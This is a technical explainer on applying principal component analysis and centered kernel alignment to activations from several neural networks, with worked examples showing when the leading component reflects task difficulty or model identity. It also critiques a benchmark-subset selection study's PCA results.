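# Principal component analysis of activations across several models: when the leading component reflects task difficulty and when it reflects architecture

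## How principal component analysis is applied to several models

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that replaces a large table of numbers with a few new variables that keep as much of the table's variation as possible. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed it in the early twentieth century, and it is now routine in fields as different as palaeontology and atmospheric science. To study a neural network, researchers record the numbers it computes while processing a set of inputs, run PCA on them, and try to work out what the leading component represents.

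When researchers apply principal component analysis to several networks, the leading component often looks similar in all of them. If the inputs are exam questions, this component may reflect how hard the questions are, as researchers might hope, or it may reflect the wording of the prompts, a few extreme values that come from the networks' design, or which network each row of the activation table came from. The result depends on the networks and, less obviously, on how the researcher lays out the table before running the analysis.

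A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector, called its activation, from the previous layer's vector. The number of coordinates in the activation is the layer's width. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer has a separate activation at each token position. A 50-token question in a model with 40 layers therefore produces 2,000 activations, typically with thousands of coordinates each. PCA over questions requires one vector per question, so researchers have to choose a layer and then either choose a token position or average over positions.

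Studies differ considerably in which layer and tokens they take activations from. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, a study of how to shorten benchmarks, use the final layer's activation at the last token of the model's output. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study of the characters that chat models can play, use a middle layer and average over every token of the response. The last token's activation comes after the whole answer and may reflect whether that answer is correct. An average over the response presumably reflects more of its subject and style, so there is no particular reason to expect the same leading component from both.

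### From a table of activations to components

Put the activations in a table $X$ with one row per item (a question, say, or an image) and one column per coordinate: $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set out the standard recipe. First subtract from each column its mean, so that every column averages zero. This step is centering. Then compute the covariance matrix

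$$S=\frac{1}{n-1}X^\top X,$$

a $p\times p$ table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates everywhere else. Now look for the direction along which the items vary most. Write the direction as a vector $a$ of length 1. The items' positions along it are the numbers $Xa$, and the variance of those positions is $a^\top S a$. Maximizing that variance, with the length of $a$ held at 1, leads to

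$$Sa=\lambda a.$$

So $a$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a vector whose direction stays the same when $S$ multiplies it. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) has the most variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Much of the confusion about comparing models comes from mixing up axes and scores. An axis is the direction $a$ in one model's own coordinates. A score is an item's position along that axis. A component's variance share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

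Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and has weights of the same sign on all nine measurements, so it amounts to overall size. PC2, with 16.7%, contrasts length with height and width, an aspect of shape. Size comes first, without anyone specifying it, because a large tooth tends to be large on every measurement, and a signal shared by many columns accounts for more of the total variance. The same arithmetic applies when the columns come from different models.

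The share of variance explained by PC1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. A centered table with $n$ rows has at most $n-1$ components with nonzero variance, however many columns it has. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred items, the number of items usually sets the limit. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), for example, runs PCA on six emotion vectors per model, which span five dimensions once centered. If the variance were spread evenly, each component would have 20%, so PC1 can never have less than that. The PC1 shares in the study range from 30% to 46%, which is clearly above the minimum but much less striking than 46% would be in a table with 500 components.

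The same scores can also be computed from the item-by-item matrix $XX^\top$, an $n\times n$ table whose entry for two items is the dot product of their activations. *Integrated Principal Components Analysis* (2018) explains that the axes are eigenvectors of the coordinate-by-coordinate matrix, while the scores are scaled eigenvectors of the item-by-item matrix. Shuffling or rotating a model's coordinates leaves the item-by-item matrix unchanged, and its size is the same whether the model has 64 coordinates or 8,192. Scores on the same items can therefore be compared between any two models, although the axes of separately trained models cannot.

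### Three ways to lay out the table

With several models and one set of items, a researcher can do one of the following.

1. Stack the models. Each model contributes $n$ rows to one long table, and a single PCA runs on the whole of it.
2. Join the models side by side. Each item keeps a single row, which holds its activation from model A, then its activation from model B, and so on.
3. Keep the models apart. PCA runs in each model separately, and the researcher correlates the scores that the same items get.

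Stacking activations from several models makes sense only if each column means the same thing in every model, which is generally not the case for separately trained networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) identifies the lack of any natural correspondence between the neurons of different networks as a central obstacle to comparing them. The networks often differ in width too. Zhang and colleagues get around this by training a linear projection for each model into a common 4,096-dimensional space. Fitting an alignment map like this can influence which signals end up with most of the variance.

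Data from several models can be joined side by side as long as every model sees the same items. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) is a clear example, though it uses model outputs instead of activations. Seven language models score the same texts for properties such as sentiment, each model's scores fill one column, and PC1 serves as the consensus of the seven.

Lu and colleagues run PCA separately on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with between 377 and 463 rows per model. Each row is the model's average activation while it plays one role, such as bard or consultant. They then measure how closely each role's vector aligns with PC1 in each model and correlate these values between models. The correlation is above 0.92 for every pair of models.

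### A worked example with two models

Suppose two models, A and B, have activations with three coordinates, and a set of questions has difficulty $t$ with mean 0 and variance 4. For a question of difficulty $t$, model A's activation is $(3, t, 0)$ and model B's is $(-3, t, 0)$. Both models encode difficulty on the second coordinate, at the same scale. They differ only on the first coordinate, which is constant within each model, so it identifies the model but contains no information about the question.

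Stacking the two models gives a first column with 3 in half of its rows and −3 in the other half, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 9 (dividing by the number of rows). The second column has variance 4 and the third has none. The columns are uncorrelated, so the eigenvalues are 9, 4 and 0. PC1 is model identity and accounts for 9/13 = 69% of the variance. On a plot of PC1 against PC2, the questions form two parallel lines, one per model, and difficulty varies along each line. Difficulty is the only thing that varies within either model, but a researcher who looked only at PC1 would conclude that it is a minor factor in both.

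The remedy is to center each model's activations separately before stacking them. Both models' activations then become $(0, t, 0)$, and PC1 reflects difficulty and explains 100% of the variance. This assumes that both models were given the same questions. If A had been given the easy half and B the hard half, separate centering would also remove the real difference in average difficulty.

Suppose instead that B encodes difficulty on its third coordinate, so that its activation is $(-3, 0, t)$. Without separate centering, PC1 is still model identity and still explains 69% of the variance. With separate centering, A's rows are $(0, t, 0)$ and B's are $(0, 0, t)$. The second and third columns each contain $t$ in half of their rows and 0 in the rest, which halves the variance of each to 2. No row has a nonzero entry in both columns, so their covariance is 0. The top two eigenvalues are therefore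 both 2, and there is no unique PC1.

Software will return an axis anyway. If it returns $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, the scores in both models rise with difficulty and the result looks like a shared component. The axis $(0,1,-1)/\sqrt2$ explains just as much variance, but along it the two models order the questions in opposite ways. Along $(0,1,0)$, A's scores vary with difficulty and B's are all zero. These patterns reflect nothing about the models except which coordinate each happens to use. Running PCA on each model separately gives the same scores, $t$, in both, up to a sign.

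Joining the activations side by side also works when $t$ is in a different coordinate in each model. Each question's row is now $(3, t, 0, -3, 0, t)$. Centering the columns turns the constants 3 and -3 into zeros, leaving two copies of $t$. Every entry of their 2 × 2 covariance matrix is 4, so its eigenvalues are 8 and 0. PC1 weights A's second coordinate and B's third equally and accounts for all the variance.

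This layout can go wrong when one model has a large signal that the other lacks. Suppose B now carries, on its second coordinate, a signal $s$ with variance 9 that is unrelated to difficulty and absent from A. B's activation is then $(-3, s, t)$. The joined table has eigenvalues 9 and 8, and its PC1 is $s$, with 53% of the variance. With separate PCAs, PC1 is difficulty in A and $s$ in B, so the two sets of PC1 scores have zero correlation, even though B's PC2 matches A's PC1 exactly. Correlating every leading component of one model with every leading component of the other would reveal this match.

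### Which signals each layout favors

The numbers in the example follow from two short identities. When models sit side by side, the item-by-item matrix of the joined table is the sum of the models' own item-by-item matrices:

$$XX^\top = X_1X_1^\top + X_2X_2^\top + \dots + X_MX_M^\top .$$

A signal that has variance $v$ in each of $M$ models therefore has eigenvalue $Mv$, if it is uncorrelated with the other signals. If its variance differs from model to model, the eigenvalue is the sum of those variances. A signal found in only one model has an eigenvalue equal to its variance $w$ in that model. With ten models, a shared signal of variance 1 outranks any single-model signal of variance below 10. This layout therefore favors properties of the items that many models encode, and more strongly as the number of models grows. Model identity cannot appear in any component, because it is constant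 across items and centering removes constants.

For a centered stack with equally many rows per model, the covariance matrix splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{stack}} = (\text{average covariance within the models}) + (\text{covariance of the models' means}).$$

The second part is model identity. With two models whose means lie a distance $d$ apart, it has variance $d^2/4$, which gives $6^2/4 = 9$ in the example. The means of $M$ models can span up to $M-1$ dimensions, so model identity can occupy several of the leading components. Centering each model separately removes this part and leaves the average of the within-model covariances. In that average, a signal with variance $v$ in every model keeps variance $v$ if it lies along the same axis in all of them, but splits into $M$ components of variance $v/M$ each if the axes are orthogonal. So if ten models are stacked without a good alignment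 map, difficulty could rank far below the leading component even if every model represents it strongly.

Real data rarely split so neatly into shared and private signals, but a component's weights on the joined columns help show which kind it is. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, PC1 explains 85% of the variance for sentiment, and its weights on the seven models lie between 0.36 and 0.39. These are close to the equal weighting of $1/\sqrt7 \approx 0.38$, so the component reflects a real consensus. Across all the constructs in the study, PC1 explains 60% on average, and for most of them particular models contribute disproportionately. A share of 60% is also weaker agreement than it may seem. If all seven columns have the same variance and every pair of models has the same correlation $r$, PC1's share is $(1+6r)/7$, so 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. Even seven unrelated columns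 would give PC1 a share of at least 14%.

### Arbitrary signs, dependence on scale, and near-ties

If $a$ solves the eigenvector equation, then so does $-a$. The sign of a component is therefore arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima point out, and different software may flip it. Difficult questions can have high PC1 scores in one model and low ones in another just because the signs differ. Two fixes are to compare absolute correlations or to orient each component by a label. After matching directions between two models, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) flips each direction so that the examples of one labeled class have the higher average score in both models.

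Both fixes have drawbacks. Orienting every component so that hard items score high guarantees that result in every model, so only the size of the correlation is informative. Absolute correlations are never negative, so even unrelated scores seem to agree somewhat by chance. Their average absolute correlation is a negligible 0.04 or so with 400 items, but about 0.38 with six items and normally distributed scores. Correlations can also remain hard to interpret after the signs are oriented. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* reports a negative correlation between PC2 coordinates after orientation and warns against reading it as evidence that the models order emotional arousal in opposite ways.

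Scale is a more serious problem, because PCA ranks directions by variance and variance depends on units. Multiplying all of model B's activations by ten increases their variances a hundredfold, so PCA of the joined table becomes practically a PCA of B. Models differ in the overall size of their activations, so some normalization is usually needed, and the choice of normalization can determine the result. In the last version of the example, where B has a private signal of variance 9, the total variance is 4 in A and 13 in B. Dividing each model's activations by the square root of its total variance gives the shared signal an eigenvalue of $1 + 4/13 \approx 1.31$ and the private signal an eigenvalue of $9/13 \approx 0.69$. This normalization switches PC1 from B's private signal to difficulty.

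A stronger step is to standardize every coordinate to variance 1. This keeps a few very large coordinates from dominating, which matters because many transformers produce massive activations. It also gives a coordinate of faint noise the same weight as one with a strong signal, a side effect that *Dynamic Principal Component Analysis* (2016) mentions in its work on air pollutants. According to Jolliffe and Cadima, the components of standardized data bear no direct relation to those of the raw data, so a PC1 from one analysis can't stand in for a PC1 from the other. The term isn't always used this way. Lu and colleagues write that they standardized their role vectors, but they only subtracted the mean.

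Then there are near-ties. The exact tie in the example may look contrived, but two eigenvalues don't have to be equal to cause trouble. They only have to be close compared with the noise in the data. The Davis–Kahan theorem puts a limit on how far an axis can turn when the covariance matrix changes, for instance because a different sample of questions produced it. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that is easy to use. For PC1 it reads

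$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\lVert \hat S - S\rVert}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the old axis and the new one, $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ is the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the original matrix $S$, and $\lVert \hat S - S\rVert$ is the largest change in variance along any single direction.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 4 and no variance changes by more than 0.5. The bound on the sine of PC1's rotation angle is $2\times0.5/5 = 0.2$, so PC1 turns by less than 12 degrees. With eigenvalues 9 and 8, as in the joined table with the private signal, the same change gives a bound of 1, which allows any angle. If a new batch of questions lowered the private signal's variance from 9 to 8.4 and raised the shared signal's from 8 to 8.6, PC1 would actually turn by 90 degrees.

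*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) interprets the gap in the theorem as signal and the change in the matrix as noise, with the axis becoming gradually less accurate as the noise grows relative to the signal. The theorem's bound covers the worst case. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a better bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix, which one would hope is roughly true of sampling noise. No better bound helps when two eigenvalues are exactly equal, because the axis is then not uniquely defined.

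When two components nearly tie, the plane they span together often stays stable even if the individual components do not. Yu and colleagues' theorem also covers groups of components, and the bound for a group depends only on the gap to the next eigenvalue outside it. In the joined table that next eigenvalue is 0, so the gap is 8, and the same change of 0.5 tilts the plane by at most about 10 degrees. If PC1 and PC2 have similar variance shares, testing whether two models share the plane is therefore safer than testing whether they share PC1.

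In *The Assistant Axis*, PC1 is similar across all three models, but the agreement drops quickly for later components. Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89 on PC2 and 0.56 on PC3, while Gemma correlates below 0.61 with either of them on PC2 and hardly at all on PC3. The later components may really differ between models, but the same pattern would appear if components with similar eigenvalues mixed differently in each model. Correlating components one at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

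### A similarity score that covers all components

Comparing components one by one is awkward when their order can change. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing two whole sets of activations at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it to the study of neural networks. The idea is to compute each model's item-by-item matrix and ask how well the two matrices agree, that is, whether items that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. For centered activations $X$ and $Y$ on the same items, the usual linear version is

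$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either model's coordinates, or multiplying all of a model's activations by one number, leaves it unchanged. Because of the centering, constant offsets between models have no effect on it.

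Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the score in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues in the first model, $\mu_j$ those in the second, and $r_{ij}$ the correlation between the items' scores on component $i$ of the first and component $j$ of the second. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,r_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

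CKA compares every component of one model with every component of the other and weights each pair by the product of its eigenvalues. Squaring the correlations makes the score independent of the components' arbitrary signs, and summing over all pairs makes it independent of their order. In the example with the private signal, A has one eigenvalue, 4, and B has two, 9 and 4. Only A's PC1 and B's PC2 correlate, so the score is $4\times4/(4\times\sqrt{97}) \approx 0.41$. CKA detects this match even though the two PC1s are uncorrelated.

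CKA gives much more weight to high-variance components. Suppose two models each have one component with eigenvalue 10 and one with eigenvalue 1. CKA is 0.99 if the large components match perfectly and the small ones not at all, and 0.01 in the reverse case. Dropping low-variance components therefore changes the item-by-item matrices little, as *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) notes from earlier work. A high CKA mostly reflects similarity between the leading components, so whatever drives those components also drives the score.

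Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting on purpose. The main alternative, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose scores correlate as highly as possible. It doesn't account for how much variance the directions have, so a match between tiny components counts as much as a match between large ones. CCA is also useless when a model has at least as many coordinates as there are items, because any score unaffected by invertible linear maps then takes the same value for all full-rank activations. The usual workaround is to keep only the leading components before running CCA.

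One test compared similarity measures on ten image networks that shared a ten-layer design but started training from different random points. For each layer of one network, a measure was correct if it rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and no variant of CCA more than 15.1%. On transformers, the design behind most language models, the results were much closer and all the methods identified layers with better than trivial accuracy, so linear CKA's large margin may not carry over.

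The same experiments give some direct evidence that leading components recur across networks. When Kornblith and colleagues colored images by their position on the first two components of one network and plotted them on the first two components of another, the color patterns matched. The subspace that two networks shared consisted mostly of the components with large eigenvalues. In the last hidden layer, it had about ten dimensions, the number of image classes in the dataset. The shared leading structure was therefore probably related largely to the labels the networks had learned to predict.

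The usual estimate of CKA is too high when there are few items and many coordinates. For example, two tables of independent random numbers, each with 100 rows and 10,000 columns, have an ordinary CKA of about 0.99. This happens because any two rows within a table are nearly at right angles, so both item-by-item matrices are close to multiples of the identity matrix. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this inflation and uses an unbiased estimate, in which a value near zero means no more agreement than chance.

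### What "difficulty" and "architecture" refer to

To show that a component follows difficulty, a researcher has to correlate its scores with some measure of difficulty, and the available measures can give different results. The most common is the pass rate, the share of models that solve the item. Zhang and colleagues average correctness over their source models, and with ten models the average can take only eleven values. Some benchmarks modify the pass rate. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, scores each item's difficulty as one minus its average result over 14 models, plus half of a term for how much the models' results vary. If two questions have the same average, the one with more varied results therefore counts as harder.

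Human labels of difficulty, such as a teacher's rating or the school year a problem is meant for, have the advantage that they do not depend on any model. However, people and language models do not find the same things hard, so a weak correlation between the component and human labels could mean either that the component has little to do with difficulty or that it follows difficulty for models rather than for people.

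The remaining approach is to fit a test model, usually from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized exams. In its simplest form the probability that test-taker $m$ solves item $i$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the test-taker's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. An item that only weak models attempted doesn't look harder than it is, because the fit takes their ability into account. The cost is an appetite for data. Zhang and colleagues argue that estimates of this sort become unreliable with only a handful of models, which is much of their reason for turning to activations.

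When difficulty is measured by pass rate, the test is fairer if the pass rate comes from models other than those whose activations are analyzed. If the same models supply both, a component that reflects whether a model is getting its own answer right will correlate with difficulty almost automatically.

"Architecture" is also ambiguous. It sometimes refers to the offset between different models' rows in a stacked table. The models' design may contribute to this offset, but two copies of one design trained from different seeds will generally have an offset too. A PC1 that separates the models in a stack therefore shows little more than that they are different models. Centering each model's rows separately removes the offset.

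"Architecture" can also refer to a pattern that all models of one design share. Centering does not remove this pattern, because it lies in how activations vary from item to item. Kornblith and colleagues found a clear example in a ResNet, an image network whose layers come in blocks with a shortcut around each block. Activations just after a shortcut resembled one another throughout the network, while activations inside the blocks did not, which produced a checkered grid in the table of similarities between layers. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks that learned the same task clustered by architecture under both CKA and a variant of CCA. Kornblith and colleagues also found much lower similarity between trained and untrained image networks than among trained ones, so design does not explain all of the similarity,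 and training must have contributed a good part of it.

A pattern of this kind can become PC1 in any of the layouts, and in a side-by-side table this depends partly on the mix of models. For example, if eight models all carry difficulty with variance 2.5, and six of them share a design that adds a pattern of variance 4 unrelated to difficulty, the pattern has eigenvalue 24 and difficulty has 20, so the pattern is PC1. Replacing two of those six with models of another design lowers the pattern's eigenvalue to 16, which makes difficulty PC1 even though it is no stronger in any model than before.

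## Benchmark questions in a space shared by ten language models

The benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the most direct report of a leading component that follows difficulty. Running a new language model on thousands of questions is slow and expensive, but a well-chosen subset of 10 to 50 questions can give a fair estimate of the full score. The study's method for choosing the subset, RepCore, places every question in a 32-dimensional space computed from the activations of ten language models. Zhang and colleagues then ran PCA in that space to find out which properties of the questions it reflects.

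### From ten models' activations to 32 dimensions

In RepCore, ten source models answer every question in a benchmark. For each model $m$ and question $i$, the researchers record $h_{m,i}$, the final layer's activation at the last output token, and a label $y_{m,i}$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each model has its own linear projection, which turns the activation into 4,096 numbers, and a small network shared by all ten models reduces these to 512, then 128, then 32. The final 32 numbers are the embedding $z_{m,i}$ of question $i$ in model $m$.

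A linear classifier predicts $y_{m,i}$ from $z_{m,i}$, and training adjusts the classifier, the shared network and the projections together to reduce errors on this single task. Training uses 70% of the questions, validation 10% and testing 20%. On the test questions, the classifier reaches an AUC of about 0.9 at best. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

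To select questions, RepCore averages each question's embedding over the ten models, groups the questions into clusters, and takes the most central question from each cluster. A new model answers only those questions, and a regression predicts its results on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks with 90 to 101 models each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 20 selected questions ranked the new models with a Spearman correlation of 0.872 to their true ranking, against 0.815 for 20 random questions. (Spearman correlation is ordinary correlation computed on ranks.)

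Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a common map on which questions that challenge models in similar ways lie close together. However, the training does not directly pull together the embeddings that different models produce for the same question. It only requires that the same classifier work on all the embeddings.

### The components on BIG-Bench Hard

For the PCA, Zhang and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 6,511 reasoning questions in 27 subtasks, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. They grouped the subtasks into five broader "ability modes": logical, language, mathematical, spatial or temporal, and knowledge. They trained RepCore on ten random sets of ten source models, which gave 100 tables of embeddings, called "snapshots", one for each model in each set.

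PCA ran separately in each snapshot, with questions as rows, so model identity could not affect any component. On average PC1 accounted for 50.12% of the variance, PC2 for 16.21% and PC3 for 9.21%. PC1's share is about 16 times the 3.1% that each component would have if the variance were spread evenly over the 32 dimensions.

The researchers compared the components with four properties of the questions. The first was the pass rate over all 101 models. The second was discrimination, the pass rate among the best 27% of models minus the pass rate among the worst 27%. The other two were subtask and ability mode. These are categories, so Spearman correlation doesn't apply, and the researchers used an effect size from the Kruskal–Wallis test instead:

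$$\epsilon^2=\frac{H-g+1}{n-g},$$

where $H$ is the test statistic, $g$ the number of groups and $n$ the number of questions. It is roughly the share of the variance in the questions' ranks that lies between groups. To separate the other properties from difficulty, they also repeated the comparisons within 20 equally large bins of questions with similar pass rates.

| Property | Measure | All questions | Within difficulty bins |
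|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Spearman correlation with PC1 | 0.46 | not applicable |
| Discrimination | Spearman correlation with PC1 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Subtask | $\epsilon^2$, component not named | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ability mode | $\epsilon^2$, component not named | not quoted | 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficulty dominates PC1, but a correlation of 0.46 seems too low for that. Its square is 0.21, so the pass rate accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the questions' ranks along PC1. Noise in the pass rate can't explain much of the remainder, because with 101 models the pass rate's standard error is at most about 0.05.

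Subtask has an effect size of 0.53, more than twice as large as 0.21, but it isn't clear which component this figure describes. The researchers quote it in a passage about PC1, which suggests that it describes PC1, but elsewhere they write that the later components carry information about task identity. The p-values in their appendices don't resolve this, because they are pooled over several properties for each component. Within the difficulty bins, the median p-values are below $10^{-190}$ for all three components. These values are a poor guide to effect size, since with 6,511 questions even a correlation of −0.11 has a p-value below $10^{-18}$.

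If the 0.53 belongs to PC1, PC1 separates subtasks better than it orders questions by difficulty. If it belongs to PC2 or PC3, most of the variation along PC1 is still unexplained.

The subtask effect is about as large within bins of questions with similar pass rates (0.54) as it is overall (0.53), so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. A component that followed only difficulty would also separate subtasks to some extent, because they differ in average difficulty, but that effect should shrink within bins.

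The reverse test would be at least as informative, and the study lacks it: does PC1 still follow the pass rate among questions from the same subtask? Suppose a benchmark has two equally large subtasks, with average pass rates of 0.7 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. Let the component be +1 for every question in the first subtask and −1 for every question in the second. It contains no information about which questions within a subtask are hard, yet its correlation with the pass rate is

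$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.2^2}}\approx 0.45.$$

The reported 0.46 could therefore come entirely from differences between subtasks. I doubt that all of it does, but the published figures don't rule that out.

The signs of the correlations also need care, because Zhang and colleagues state no rule for orienting the components. Without such a rule, some of the 100 correlations with the pass rate would be positive and others negative, and the median would depend on which sign was more common. They can't have used absolute values throughout, because the figure for discrimination is negative (−0.11). If they oriented each PC1 so that easy questions score high, this figure means that easier questions separate strong models from weak ones slightly less well.

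The study also doesn't report how strongly the PC1 scores of different models correlate. If two models' PC1 scores each have a correlation of 0.46 with the pass rate, the correlation between the two sets of scores can be anywhere from −0.58 to 1. It would be 0.21 if they were related only through the pass rate.

The analysis covers one benchmark, and RepCore trains a new network for each benchmark, so PC1 could reflect something else on GSM8K. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* that researchers commonly assumed different benchmarks draw on a shared internal structure but had never verified this in activations. They describe the convergence between models as task-selective.

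### How training on correctness shapes PC1

A bigger problem for interpreting PC1 is that RepCore's training uses correctness labels. The classifier's predicted probability of a correct answer is $p=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)})$, where $w$ is a fixed direction in the 32-dimensional space and $b$ a constant. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $\ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, whose gradient with respect to the embedding is

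$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=(p-y)\,w.$$

At any point in training, $w$ is the same for every question and model, so the loss falls fastest when embeddings of correct answers move one way along $w$ and those of wrong answers move the opposite way. Embeddings also shift in other directions as the shared network's weights change, but only spread along $w$ lowers the loss. This makes $w$ a strong candidate for PC1, whatever the original activations looked like.

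Suppose the 32 dimensions start with variance 1 each and training raises the variance along $w$ to 31. That direction then has 31/62 = 50% of the total, almost exactly PC1's reported share. Each of the other components would have only 1.6%, but PC2 and PC3 actually have 16.21% and 9.21%. So the embeddings must contain other substantial structure, and subtask is the obvious candidate. Training on correctness can also favor separating questions by subtask. If a model solves 90% of the questions in one subtask and 40% in another, knowing the subtask helps a lot in predicting whether its answer is correct.

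A direction that predicts one model's correctness will usually correlate with the pass rate anyway, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The pass rate also includes the source models, but they are only 10 of the 101, so the overlap probably matters little. A more serious concern is that the PCA covers all the questions, including the 70% whose labels the network was trained on. The correlation on the roughly 1,300 test questions alone would be better evidence.

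The activations may still contain information about difficulty. The AUC on test questions shows that they contain at least information about correctness, but it is unknown how much of the variance this information accounted for before training. A direction with a tiny share of the variance in the original activations could become PC1 once the network has amplified it.

Zhang and colleagues ran several controls, all of which kept the correctness labels. In one, they grouped questions by the source models' right and wrong answers instead of by the embeddings. With 30 questions, the average ranking correlation fell from 0.868 to 0.850, so the embeddings add some useful information beyond the labels. In another, they changed the width and depth of the shared network, and the average correlation on BIG-Bench Hard stayed between 0.841 and 0.845.

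The simplest missing control is to run PCA on each model's original activations, which requires no shared space, and correlate the PC1 scores with the pass rate. Another is to retrain RepCore with the correctness labels shuffled among the questions. If PC1 still correlated with the pass rate, the labels could not be the reason. Researchers could also align the models without correctness labels and leave most of the pipeline unchanged.

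### Selecting questions with one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested how useful each component is for selecting questions by repeating the selection on BIG-Bench Hard with only part of the space. If PC1 mattered most because it reflects difficulty, one might expect it to be the most useful. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of new models, along with their result for random selection.

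| Basis for selecting questions | 10 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.907 |
| PC2 | 0.662 | 0.853 | 0.907 |
| PC3 | 0.689 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| PC1 and PC2 | 0.689 | 0.871 | 0.917 |
| All 32 dimensions | 0.718 | 0.870 | 0.913 |
| Random | 0.668 | 0.852 | 0.905 |

Questions chosen using PC1 alone rank models about as well as questions chosen at random or using PC2 or PC3. The average error in the estimated scores is lower with PC1 than with random selection (0.101 against 0.122 with 10 questions), but this whole improvement may come from the regression RepCore applies, which is based on the source models' results. The random baseline uses only a model's accuracy on the chosen questions.

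The researchers also note that PC1 and PC2 together begin to outperform the full space as the subsets grow, and they suggest that these two components concentrate the signals that generalize best. The advantage is 0.001 with 30 questions and 0.004 with 50. The full method's standard deviation across the ten sets of source models is 0.015 with 30 questions and 0.006 with 50, so these differences are too small to support a strong conclusion.

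This doesn't count against the difficulty interpretation either. A random sample already contains easy, medium and hard questions in about the right proportions, so even a perfect measure of difficulty might not improve on it much.

### Source models from a single family

RepCore's ten source models normally come from a mix of families, but Zhang and colleagues also tested it with all ten from one family. Averaged over the five benchmarks with 30 questions, the ranking correlation was 0.868 for mixed pools, 0.848 for Qwen models and 0.686 for Llama models. On the benchmark with images, Ovis models replaced Qwen and InternVL models replaced Llama. They attribute the drop to architectural bias.

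The figure of 0.686 looks like a mistake. The appendix lists the five results behind it as 0.879, 0.862, 0.898, 0.802 and 0.876, which average 0.863. The figures for Qwen and the mixed pools match their appendix values. With the corrected average, the Llama and mixed pools differ by only 0.005, and the Llama pool does slightly better on two of the five benchmarks.

That leaves a drop of 0.020 for Qwen. Models in one family generally share training data and methods as well as a design, so even this small drop may not be an architecture effect. The drop is also in how well the selected questions rank models. The researchers did not repeat the PCA on single-family pools, so whether the family changes PC1 remains unknown.

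The range of ability in the pool makes a larger difference. The correlation falls to 0.778 with only the ten strongest models as sources, and to 0.799 with only the ten weakest. This makes sense if the method depends on difficulty. Ten strong models all solve most of the easier questions, so their labels can't distinguish an easy question from a moderately hard one. Labels from ten weak models are similarly uninformative about the harder questions, most of which those models all fail.

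### When the rows are models instead of questions

In RepCore the rows are questions, so a component can describe only how questions differ. Much of the published PCA on language models instead has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and the leading component usually reflects the models' general ability. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because both start from how well models do on test questions.

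An idealized table of scores makes the difference clear. Let model $m$'s score on question $i$ be

$$y_{m,i}=c+a_m+d_i,$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $c$ is a constant. With models as rows, centering subtracts each question's average over the models. This removes $d_i$ completely, and PC1 is ability, with 100% of the variance. With questions as rows, centering subtracts each model's average over the questions. This removes $a_m$, and PC1 is difficulty, again with 100%. The numbers in the table are the same both times.

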